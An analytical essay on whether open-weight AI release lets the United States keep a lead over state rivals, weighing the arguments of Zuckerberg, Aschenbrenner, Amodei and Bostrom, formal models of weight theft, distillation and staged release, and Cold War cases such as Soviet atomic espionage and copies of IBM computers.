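# Can open AI development keep a lead over state rivals with closed, secure programmes?

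## The argument for openness and the argument against it

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and offer outsiders access, if at all, through a paid or restricted service, while developers of open-weight models post the weights for anyone to download. For a company this is mostly a commercial choice. Governments care about it because a general-purpose model that writes office software can also help with cyberattacks, weapons research and building better models.

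In the United States, the debate over whether to publish AI models has become an argument about China. Some people hold that America should publish its models because China will get them anyway and because America is good at open innovation. Others answer that tighter security and export controls (government licensing rules on selling chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad) can slow a rival state, and that publishing models gives away America's lead. The leading American models of 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are mostly closed, while the leading Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, are mostly open-weight and generally trail the best closed American ones, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

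### What a developer can publish

A rival gains something different from each thing a developer releases. Research papers share algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve models or make them cheaper to train. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the finished model in private and retrain it for new purposes, but cannot see how the developer made it. Training data and code would let an outsider repeat the developer's work, but few leading developers release them.

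The Open Source Initiative, which keeps a widely used definition of open-source software, reserves the term "open-source AI" for systems that come with enough code, parameters and information about the data for others to use, study, modify and share them. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) points out that the best-known Chinese models do not meet this standard because their makers keep most of the training recipe private. In 2023 the Initiative refused to call Meta's Llama 2 open source because Meta's licence restricts its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*. So when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, writes "open source", he mostly means open-weight.

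### Zuckerberg's argument of July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 together with a letter from Zuckerberg, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Most of the letter is about what developers and Meta gain. A short passage deals with China, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. America's strength is decentralised, open innovation.
2. Its adversaries are very good at espionage.
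3. Weights are easy to carry off, since a model fits on a thumb drive.
4. Technology companies cannot stop a state from taking them.
5. Closing the models would therefore leave them with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without.
6. Closed development would also hamper American innovation, and so raise the chance that America does not lead at all.

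Zuckerberg concludes that America should build a strong open ecosystem and have its leading companies work closely with the government and allies to win a "sustainable first-mover advantage".

The claim that companies cannot stop a state from stealing their models is stronger here than in the letter, where Zuckerberg writes only that most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make theft harder. His argument depends on the stronger claim, because if companies are merely careless, the obvious remedy is to improve their security, and their carelessness is no reason to publish the models.

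Even the stronger version of the argument is incomplete. A published model is available to every government on the day of release, with instructions. A rival that relies on theft may get the model months later or never, and has to steal the next one too. Keeping models closed is useless against a rival only if theft is quick, reliable and repeatable, and the letter offers no evidence on how close real espionage comes to that.

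Closed models do not entirely shut out America's allies either. A start-up in Warsaw can pay for one by the query, but it cannot freely alter the model or count on keeping access to it. The worry about losing access has some substance. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July 2026 that Washington's unpredictable way of granting access to advanced American models was itself pushing customers towards Chinese open-weight ones.

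Elsewhere in the letter, Zuckerberg says he expects AI development to stay so competitive that releasing any one model gives away no great advantage over the next best, and much of his argument depends on this. If he is right, a developer loses little by publishing a model, but the lead that America is supposed to sustain is also small.

### Two meanings of "first-mover advantage"

The phrase can mean a lead in time, measured by how many months a rival country lags in reaching the same capability. It can also mean the lasting benefits of being first, such as users, revenue and technical standards built around the leader's product. Zuckerberg's word "sustainable" suggests the second meaning, while his warning that America might not lead at all suggests the first.

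A lead in time is different from the lasting benefits of wide adoption, and an argument for one often fails to establish the other. A country could keep its best model closed and stay half a year ahead while the world's programmers build on a rival's free model, or it could give its model away and become everyone's default supplier with no lead in time. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan describes open models as possible global standards with "geostrategic value". Rogin and Frankel quote that passage in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* and describe the corresponding fear that Beijing could gain influence over the technical standards and safety rules in software that hospitals, banks and armies use for decades. A Chinese model could give Beijing that influence without being the best in the world, if it were good, cheap and available.

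Zuckerberg's opponents mostly care about the lead in time.

### Aschenbrenner: the secrets are worth guarding

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a few weeks before Zuckerberg's letter. The two men nearly agree about espionage. In his chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner describes a model as a large file that a spy can steal and compares security at the leading labs to that of a random start-up. He predicts that the labs will leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to China within 12 to 24 months. By AGI he means AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people.

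Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion because he thinks theft is preventable. Perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and a laboratory can vet and monitor dozens of people. Quantitative trading firms already manage something like this, even though an hour's conversation could give away their edge. Weights are harder to protect. A security expert he consulted thought that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still get the weights if it made them its first priority, and that only something close to a government project could reduce the probability to single digits. So Aschenbrenner largely grants that companies cannot stop a state by themselves, but he thinks they could with enough government involvement.

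He also rejects the idea that America's strength lies in open innovation, at least for the most capable models. Nearly all progress in methods for those models now happens inside a few laboratories, he writes, and academia is "surprisingly irrelevant". Those laboratories have stopped publishing their advances. He estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed roughly threefold each year. At that pace, the tenfold to hundredfold advantage that he thinks secrecy could protect amounts to two to four years of progress. He guesses that the chip controls of the time raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold, so a single year of leaked insights would cancel the effect of those controls.

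Aschenbrenner answers the objection that security slows research by arguing that it is better to move at 90% of full speed and keep an edge than to move at full speed and keep 0% of it because a rival steals everything at once. This compares the best case for security, perfect secrecy with a small slowdown, to the worst case for openness, instant and total leakage. Real programmes would fall somewhere in between. The argument also assumes that closed research loses only a tenth of its speed, which Zuckerberg disputes, and neither of them provides a measurement.

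*Situational Awareness* argues that it would be too risky for America to let its secrets leak and rely on speed to stay ahead, because China may be able to build power stations and data centres faster and may be less cautious with what it builds. Aschenbrenner also wants a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, to leave time to make very powerful systems safe before a rival has them. This part of his case assumes that AGI will arrive soon, which Kannegieter questioned in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). It also applies less to ordinary models than his tone suggests. Aschenbrenner himself writes that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would not matter much, and by the same reasoning neither would publishing a similar model.

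### Amodei: the chips decide

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong open-weight models at low cost, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important. Many people had taken that success as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the closed model Claude.

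Amodei argues that a model's performance rises smoothly with spending on training. For example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A new insight lowers the cost of every level of performance, so that the 40% model might now cost $5 million. Companies still spend as much as before, or more, and get a smarter model. An insight therefore multiplies what a company can do with its chips. Suppose we measure each side's effective resources as chips times efficiency, a formula that is not Amodei's own. If every insight leaks to both sides, the efficiency terms cancel, and the lead depends only on the ratio of chips.

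Amodei writes that DeepSeek's model came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual yearly fall. He expects the next stage to take millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027. If China could get them, two powers would have very capable AI. Otherwise, America and its allies would have it alone, at least for a while, and they might turn a "temporary lead" into a "durable advantage" because AI can help to build better AI. Amodei offers this only as a possibility, but it connects the two meanings of first-mover advantage.

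The essay doesn't cover stolen weights or open release, but he discussed both in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on technology and China. He said it would be "quite challenging" to protect the most powerful models from state theft for two years, but possible with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, as they get better at cyber defence. His interviewer reminded him that some eighteen months earlier he had said a state that made theft its top priority would succeed. He also thought two years was the longest feasible lead, and suggested spending perhaps six months of it on safety. He did not want a very powerful model to reach China by theft or by release, but thought neither was a concern with a weaker model.

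So Amodei thinks closure still denies a rival something, because a government short of chips cannot do much at scale with a model it has stolen. He added in the interview that running a stolen model is fairly easy, while using it to develop the next one is much harder. But his argument also weakens the case against openness. If chips decide the contest, publishing a model does less harm than Aschenbrenner fears, because a rival that downloads it faces the same shortage. The two critics of openness disagree about what most needs protecting. Aschenbrenner ranks guarding algorithmic insights well above chip controls, while Amodei calls well-enforced chip controls the most important determinant of the outcome.

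### What a "closed, secure programme" assumes about the rival

All of this assumes that the rival runs the kind of closed, secure programme that worries Americans, one whose researchers read American papers, download American weights, use whatever their intelligence services obtain, and publish nothing. Every American publication then helps both sides, while the rival's discoveries help only the rival. To stay ahead, the open country has to invent faster by a wide enough margin to offset what it gives away.

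If open exchange speeds up invention, as Zuckerberg's first premise holds, researchers in a closed programme should invent more slowly because they cannot share their work. They also need the skill to turn copied material into working capability, which is called absorption. The central question is whether these handicaps outweigh the one-way flow of knowledge to the closed programme, and neither side's texts settle it.

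The Chinese developers of 2026 are a poor match for the description of state rivals with closed, secure programmes. They publish their models' weights, and programmers they do not employ contribute improvements. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that this is especially useful to a company trying to catch up. American laboratories also learn from Chinese ones. Amodei expected laboratories in both countries to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency methods, to the extent that the Americans had not already found them.

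### The argument restated in August 2026

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg no longer relies on the espionage premise. He argues instead that competitors copy and absorb innovations "within months", so no one can hold a long lead, but that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. He concludes that America should build energy and data centres faster and avoid any policy that delays American releases, even by a month. He also backs export controls on chips, which he credits with slowing foreign laboratories, and so now agrees with Amodei that policy can hold a rival back.

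The case for openness now rests more on lasting benefits and on dispersing power. Zuckerberg argues that wide distribution is the best way to ensure that the world's leading systems carry American values. He told Axios in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks that others discuss. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models and wants America to make better ones. He therefore defends distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Chinese laboratories could use the same principle to justify distilling American models, which would shorten the two-month leads he prizes.

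If two months at the front are worth so much, a company that publishes its best weights on the first day gives up a valuable lead. Meta does not publish its best weights this way. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*), and in April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, unlike its earlier ones (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026 it announced two closed frontier models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and a few days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open (AFP, 2026, *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse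 Spark Open*). He expects Chinese developers to use the open model, and welcomes it.

It is sensible to pursue both kinds of advantage by keeping the newest model closed to preserve the lead in time and offering the older one for free to win users. But this is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter. If spies can take whatever they like, keeping Wonder closed does not keep it from China, so there must be other reasons for doing so.

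### Who gains from which answer

Meta earns its money from advertising, $59.36 billion of it in a single quarter according to PPC Land, which also found that the 2026 essay never uses the word "advertising". Cheap, plentiful models are an input to that business. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's platform, as he felt Meta had depended on Apple's. The first reason is now weaker, because Meta sells access to its models, charging one cent a picture for image generation.

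Chip and cloud companies profit from heavy use of AI models, whichever ones people run. Microsoft and Nvidia were among more than 20 companies that urged the White House in July 2026 not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and GZERO Media notes that such models raise demand for their services and chips. *Behind the open-source fight, China has already found solid footing* makes the same point about the companies' motives, but it appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that has its own interest in the dispute. Nvidia also has an interest in selling chips to China, which puts it at odds with Amodei on export controls too.

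Sellers of closed models have the most to lose from free ones. Any cloud provider can offer an open-weight model, and competition pushes the price down. Hindustan Times reported that in July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure output) for one of its own models, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. On one set of tests, DeepSeek's most capable system cost an average of $0.04 a task and Anthropic's Fable cost $2.75. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), and Anthropic was the only major laboratory that declined to sign the companies' letter. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that openness was mostly a "red herring" in business because a strong competing model hurts a seller whether or not anyone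 can download it, but the 2026 prices make that harder to believe.

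## What formal models say about openness, theft and the size of a lead

A country's lead in capability depends on how fast it improves its models and on how long its rival takes to reach the same level:

**capability gap = leader's pace × follower's lag in months**

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a closed American developer gains 10 points a month on some scale of capability and its rival reaches each level seven months later, so the gap is 70 points. If publishing everything cut the rival's lag to three months, the developer would have to gain 23.3 points a month to keep that gap, which is 2.33 times its closed pace (7 ÷ 3). Now suppose spies have already cut the rival's lag behind the closed developer to four months. Staying closed then keeps a gap of only 40 points, which open development would match at 1.33 times the closed pace (4 ÷ 3).

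The dispute therefore depends on how much closed developers leak and how much openness speeds up development. Aschenbrenner guesses that a secure laboratory works at 90% of full speed, which would make open development about 1.11 times as fast. If rivals trail open developers by three months, that speed-up offsets the loss from openness only if closure would have added ten days or less to the lead. Zuckerberg's argument requires a much larger speed-up, much leakier laboratories, or some of both.

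The formula simplifies by assuming that capability lies on a single scale, that the leader's pace is steady, that the rival follows and never overtakes, and that the lag stays the same however fast the leader moves. The extra speed also preserves only the gap in capability. The lead in time still falls from seven months to three, and moving faster doesn't restore it. That matters to anyone who, like Aschenbrenner and Amodei, wants to use some of that time to make powerful systems safe.

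A leader's pace may also depend on what others publish. The LessWrong forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* gives a simple formal model in which a closed developer's revenue depends on how much better its product is than the best free one. When the free product improves, the closed developer earns less from its next upgrade, or at best the same, which can weaken its reason to pay for that upgrade.

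### Several leaks at once

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats the lag as random, whereas the illustration used a known number. It considers a laboratory that has already trained a powerful AI model and must decide whether to release it. If the laboratory withholds the model, "sophisticated adversaries", such as state agencies or well-funded criminals, look for an adequate substitute, meaning another way to get the capability they want.

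Commey assumes that the time they need follows an exponential distribution with rate λ (lambda), so their chance of succeeding in the next week is the same however long they have been trying. The average wait is 1/λ, and the probability that they have succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−λt).

An adversary can try several channels at once: its own research, theft, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, or another country's release. It uses whichever succeeds first. If the channels are independent, their rates simply add up:

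**λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …**

Commey's starting value for the adversary is 0.95 a year. He does not divide it among the channels, so the split here is illustrative: 0.35 for independent development, 0.25 for theft and 0.35 for distillation.

| Channels the defender has stopped | Combined rate per year | Average wait | Chance that the adversary has a substitute within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% |
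| Theft | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Distillation | 0.60 | 1.67 years | 45% |
| Theft and distillation | 0.35 | 2.86 years | 30% |

Stopping theft on its own adds about four and a half months to the average wait. If distillation has already stopped, stopping theft adds more than fourteen months. A laboratory that secures its weights therefore gains rather little if customers distil its models at scale, and stopping distillation likewise gains little if the weights can still be stolen. Even with perfect security, the rival still has its own research, which here takes 2.86 years on average. Only slowing that research, as chip controls are meant to do, could lengthen the wait further.

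Real channels are probably not independent. A single break-in could yield both the weights and the methods behind them, and a government that finds theft difficult might move the money into research. Commey leaves such responses to future work. The constant rate is also a little odd for independent development, since it implies that a team a year into its work on a model is no closer to finishing than one that started yesterday.

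### What withholding delays and what release gives away

The adversary isn't the only one waiting. Commey also includes a scattered population of defenders, such as software maintainers and small organisations, who could use the model to protect themselves. They too look for substitutes when the laboratory withholds it, and he sets their rate at 0.70 a year. His first proposition measures how much time each group spends with the capability when access is restricted, counting later years for less:

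**discounted access = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]**

Here ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. Restriction gives the adversary more access than the defenders exactly when the adversary finds substitutes faster. At his starting values, the adversary gets 73% of the discounted access that immediate release would have given it, and the defenders get 67%. In the illustration above, stopping theft would lower the adversary's rate to 0.70 and remove its advantage, though the advantage disappears entirely only because of the split used there.

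The second proposition bears more directly on a contest between states. Release gives an adversary something only if it would not have had a substitute anyway. If q is the usefulness of the model to a group, the expected capability that release adds for that group by time t is:

**added capability = q × e^(−λt)**

At a rate of 0.95, an adversary has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year, so releasing the model adds 39% of its usefulness to what the adversary could expect to have by then. If theft and distillation are stopped, the figure is 70%, so release helps the adversary more when security is good. After three years, the figures fall to 6% with theft and distillation and 35% without them, which helps to explain why a company might guard its newest model and release an old one.

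If a model is equally useful to the adversary and the defenders, releasing it adds more for whichever is slower to find substitutes, which at Commey's rates is the defenders. A model that is much more useful for attack than for defence can reverse this. In Commey's example, the adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 2 and the defenders at a rate of 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to the adversary. After a year, release still adds more for the adversary (0.68 against 0.61).

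Commey's third proposition gives a threshold at which publishing becomes better than controlled access, in a simplified case where harm rises in proportion to the adversary's capability. Imagine first an adversary with no other way of getting the model. Take the net loss to society from publishing in that case, and divide it by the total harm the adversary could do if it had the model from the first day. Call the result θ (theta). If θ lies between 0 and 1, publishing is better once the adversary's rate exceeds:

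**threshold rate = ρθ / (1 − θ)**

If θ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.525 a year. An adversary's rate is above this when it has all three channels, and remains above it when only theft is stopped, so publishing is better in both cases. The rate falls to 0.35, making control the better choice, only when both theft and distillation stop. Partial success at security can therefore leave the decision unchanged. There may also be no threshold. Control is better whatever the adversary's rate if misuse by ordinary criminals is bad enough, and publishing is always better if the benefits of openness are large enough.

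Commey separately considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model does not hinder that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. This is close to Zuckerberg's espionage argument if its premise is fully accepted. Withholding can still be right if it keeps the model from people who have no substitute, or if publishing risks an irreversible loss, since a developer cannot recall published weights.

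### How much weight Commey's numbers can bear

Commey ranks four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders before public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. At his starting values, the head start does best, with safeguarded open weights close behind. But the best head start lasts 1.72 years, near the two-year maximum he allows, and he warns against treating that length as a recommendation.

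He then solved the model for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in only 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges, but in 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The assumed benefits of release and damage from a disaster at a provider of controlled access affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly adversaries found substitutes.

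No one has measured the inputs either. Commey lists six quantities that someone making a real decision would need to know, starting with how long a sophisticated actor takes to get an adequate substitute through any channel. His 0.95 is an assumption, and everything calculated from it here depends on that assumption.

He also differs from Zuckerberg and his opponents in asking which policy is best for society and who gets access, rather than which country leads. A policy could be good for the world and still make America lose its lead. The laboratory in his model finishes its work before choosing how open to be, so openness cannot speed it up. His account of delay still applies, though: leaks add up, and publishing gives a rival only what it would otherwise still lack.

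### Bostrom: openness narrows the leader's margin

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered how openness affects the AI race. He mostly used "openness" to mean the prompt release of source code and the free publication of algorithms and insights. He was writing before the debate over releasing the weights of large language models.

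His main argument is that openness removes some of the differences that put one developer ahead of another. The main difference left is unequal access to computing power and data, much as in Amodei's later argument about chips. More developers can then get close to the frontier, and the leader's advantage shrinks.

Bostrom worries about this because a developer only two months ahead could not stop for six months of safety work without losing the lead to someone less careful. Aschenbrenner later wanted a long lead for the same reason. A leader also needs some slack to adopt a safety measure that makes its system slower.

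Bostrom reviews mixed evidence on whether openness speeds up AI progress. Sharing saves researchers from duplicating each other's work, and talented people like to work where they can publish, but a firm that cannot profit from its ideas may spend less on finding them. He concludes that a single developer's decision to be more open plausibly speeds up progress, while a general rule that pushed everyone towards openness could speed it up or slow it down. He also cites an economic model by Saint-Paul in which even philanthropic open research can slow growth by crowding out too much commercial research.

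Bostrom expects more openness at the margin to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, so it seems unlikely to provide the needed multiplier of 2.33, or even 1.33. But he was describing a field in which the leading companies already published regularly, so a little more openness could not have changed much. Opening up the closed laboratories of 2026 would be a bigger step, and might have a bigger effect in both directions.

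Bostrom suggests that a developer could start out open and close later, because anything published early will have spread by the final stage anyway. But he adds that a promise of openness means little if the developer can withdraw it at the critical moment. He considers what is good for the world and explicitly sets aside the tactical advantage of particular groups, but some of the drawbacks he identifies, such as a closer race, amount to the leader losing its lead.

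### When a developer gains by publishing

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats the contest as a race between companies or countries, each of which chooses to open or close its model. A player that opens its model gains benefits from the community, such as bug fixes, improvements and easier recruitment. Its rivals also gain, because they can study and build on the released model. Each player wants to maximise its own position minus that of its best rival.

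With two players, a developer gains by publishing if the community adds more to its own position than the release adds to its rival's. Suppose the leader stands at 10 and its rival at 7. If publishing would add 1 to the leader and 2 to the rival, the lead would fall from 3 to 2, so the leader stays closed. The leader would learn little from the rival's model, so publishing it might add 1 to the rival and only 0.5 to the leader. That would cut the lead to 2.5, so the rival publishes.

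Mladenovic and colleagues expect that, in general, developers who are behind have more reason to publish, which fits the pattern of 2026 well. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) similarly finds, from the economics of the firm, that a company has stronger reasons to stay closed when its quality lead over open alternatives is larger.

When there is a third player, a leading American company can correctly judge that publishing serves its own interests and still reduce America's lead over China. This is because a developer cares only about the rival closest behind it. If two American companies are at 10 and 8 and a Chinese one is at 5, the leader might publish work that adds 1 to its own position, 0.5 to its American competitor's and 3 to the Chinese company's. The new positions are 11, 8.5 and 8. The leader's margin over its nearest rival has grown from 2 to 2.5, but America's lead over China has shrunk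 from 5 to 3.

The result depends on the assumption that the gains from publishing are fixed and add up independently, and the researchers do not estimate their size. They also assume that a closed model gives rivals nothing. Theft is easy to add in the two-player case. If a rival would get half the benefit anyway by stealing or distilling the model, publishing gives it only the other half. In the first example, the rival's extra gain would fall from 2 to 1, and the leader would be indifferent between publishing and staying closed. With any more leakage, the leader would do better to publish. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument therefore works in this model only if leakage is high or the community's contribution is large.

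### A head start for one side

A laboratory can give a model to defenders first and to everyone else later, rather than publishing it immediately or withholding it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first. It either withholds the model from both sides or sets the length of the defender's head start, where zero means immediate public release. The defender then races to fix software flaws before the attacker exploits them.

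The defender has more to do than the attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, which takes about nine weeks in the model. The attacker has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch once it ships, and then build a working exploit.

When both sides get better models at the same time, the defender hardly benefits. Moving both from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, raised the frequency of attacks in the game from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and barely changed the defender's losses. Giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks early brought the frequency back to 0.27. The defender benefited from having a better model than the attacker, and neither releasing a model immediately nor withholding it from everyone provides that advantage.

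Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, giving selected partners early access through Project Glasswing. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release.

The exact length of the head start is less informative than it seems, because the researchers chose how heavily to penalise delay, and five simulated experts, all running on one OpenAI model, estimated how well each AI system performs each step. When the researchers varied those estimates within the range of the experts' disagreement, a head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

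More important for a contest with a state, the attacker in this game gets the new model only when the laboratory releases it. If we borrow Commey's rate of 0.95 a year for finding a substitute, an adversary has about a 35% chance of finding one before a 24-week head start ends. Under Commey's formula and assumed speed of deployment, defenders have about a 58% chance of fully deploying their protection before the adversary finds a substitute or the model is publicly released, compared with 68% if the adversary had no substitutes. On these numbers, the head start is still useful despite the risk of substitutes, but a much faster adversary could make it nearly worthless.

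### A rival that reads everything and publishes nothing

Zuckerberg's opponents worry about a contest in which America publishes its work and its rival reads it without publishing its own. A formula that Bostrom devised for a different purpose helps to show the effect of this. Bostrom assumes that building a very advanced AI takes several key ideas, that each researcher finds each idea at a steady rate, and that a group succeeds when it has all of them. He used the formula to show that secrecy favours large groups by more than their size would suggest, because a small group must find every idea by itself.

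The next example has 12 American research teams, 6 rival teams and three ideas to find. Each team has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding any given idea during the period. The numbers are again invented, and for now anyone can use a published idea at once.

| Who shares with whom | Chance that an American group has all three ideas | Chance that the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Four secretive American laboratories; secretive rival | 7% | 9% |
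| American laboratories share privately; secretive rival | 34% | 9% |
| America publishes; secretive rival | 34% | 58% |
| Both publish | 58% | 58% |
| American laboratories share privately; rival publishes | 58% | 9% |

The first two rows support part of Zuckerberg's case. When America's four companies keep secrets from one another, America is slightly less likely to succeed than its rival, despite having twice as many teams. Sharing greatly improves its chances. But the companies could get the same benefit by sharing only among themselves, though this might be hard to arrange between competitors, and preventing leaks might be even harder.

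When America publishes and the rival does not, the rival's chance is 58% and America's is 34%. If openness doubled the Americans' rate of discovery, their chance would rise to 75%, but the rival's would still be higher, at 86%. As long as copying is instant, a country that reads everything cannot fall behind the country that publishes it, however fast the publisher makes discoveries. This follows from the formula at the start of the section, in which the gap is zero when the lag is zero.

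A rival's secrecy makes America worse off, but in these models it does not strengthen the case for America to stop publishing. In the table, publishing reduces America's advantage by 49 percentage points whether or not the rival publishes. The two-player race of Mladenovic and colleagues has the same property, because the benefit of reading the rival's work is the same whether or not America publishes its own. The rival's secrecy would matter to the decision if the rival were willing to open up in return, since America could then use its own openness to bargain.

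Bostrom points out that in practice it takes time and effort to understand and implement someone else's idea, so whoever has it first keeps an effective monopoly for a while even after publishing it. He adds that firms often do original research partly to build the skill they need to use other people's research. Amodei argues that a shortage of chips could also slow the rival. If America publishes everything, its lead over a secretive rival can come only from delays like these, and they have to give America a bigger advantage than the rival gets from its own secret discoveries.

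## Historical cases: the atomic bomb, Soviet computing and Western science

During the Cold War the United States guarded its bomb designs, sold its computers and published most of its basic science. The Soviet Union collected all three. These cases give some idea of how much time a follower saves by taking other people's work, a number that had to be assumed in the formal models.

### Atomic spies and Soviet plutonium

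Soviet intelligence infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, although it was a closed programme under wartime guard. One spy, Oscar Seborer, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a scientist from Britain. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it" (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Papers Past).

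Even so, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Dean thought that Fuchs had saved it between one and two years. In a conversation decades later, recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists mentioned estimates that all the Western scientists who helped the Soviets had together saved them about two years.

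A book review published by the CIA goes further and calls the 1949 test the "direct result" of espionage. But in 1946, long before anyone caught Fuchs, American intelligence had forecast that the Soviets might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Nobody can know how long the bomb would have taken without spies, and some of the witnesses had reputations to defend. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit for the bomb, which angered the scientists so much that they published the secret record of their own work. History Today notes that they freely admitted the intelligence had helped them avoid mistaken approaches, but it had also left them many questions to solve.

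If espionage saved six months to two years, the Soviet lag without it would have been 55 to 73 months, so the spies cut the lag by 11% to 33%. If theft shortened a seven-month lag in AI by the same proportion, a closed developer would keep a lead of 4.7 to 6.2 months. An open developer whose rival trailed by three months would have to move 1.6 to 2.1 times as fast as the closed one to keep an equal gap in capability, which is a lot to expect from openness. But there is no particular reason to expect the same proportion in AI, because a stolen bomb design is no use without plutonium, which a stolen model file doesn't need.

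Soviet spying was very good but saved little time, partly because the Soviets made poor use of it at first. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the scientific side of the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues that he was reading American secrets. According to the historian David Holloway, whose work the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) describes, Kurchatov proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves. Stalin and his ministers were well informed about the American project but felt no urgency to speed up their own, even when the first American test was close. A KGB officer blamed this on the doubts of Lavrentiy Beria, the minister in charge of the secret police.

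The other reason is industrial. Flerov pointed out that Soviet workers still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. They also needed uranium, and in 1950 Dean said that the Soviets were very rapidly exhausting deposits in Czechoslovakia and Saxony, which they had controlled only since the war. In a hypothetical programme, designing the bomb takes five years and making the plutonium takes four, and the two jobs run side by side. Stealing the design might cut the design work to two years, but the bomb would be ready only one year sooner because the plutonium would still take four.

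In Commey's model, each channel can deliver a complete substitute by itself, whereas Fuchs's drawings were useless without a reactor. The bomb fits Amodei's emphasis on hardware better than it fits Commey's model.

### Copying IBM

In the 1960s Soviet planners decided to build Ryad, a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360. The date is uncertain, since Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, wrote that a senior Soviet academician had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, while the official history dated the decision to December 1969. The System/360 was not secret. IBM sold it commercially, and Soviet engineers had read about it in foreign publications. According to Time, KGB agents evidently also took one from West Germany.

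The Soviet plan to build computers that behaved like IBM's let the Soviet bloc run software that IBM had already written. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) concluded that by the 1980s the bloc was apparently using most of the IBM system software released before 1978, and two Soviet copies of smaller American machines ran the original maker's programs without modification.

The gap remained all the same. The CIA estimated the American lead as follows, mostly by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products:

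| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor random-access memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes (Ryad) | 7 to 8 years; about 4 more if quantity, quality and value for money count |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |

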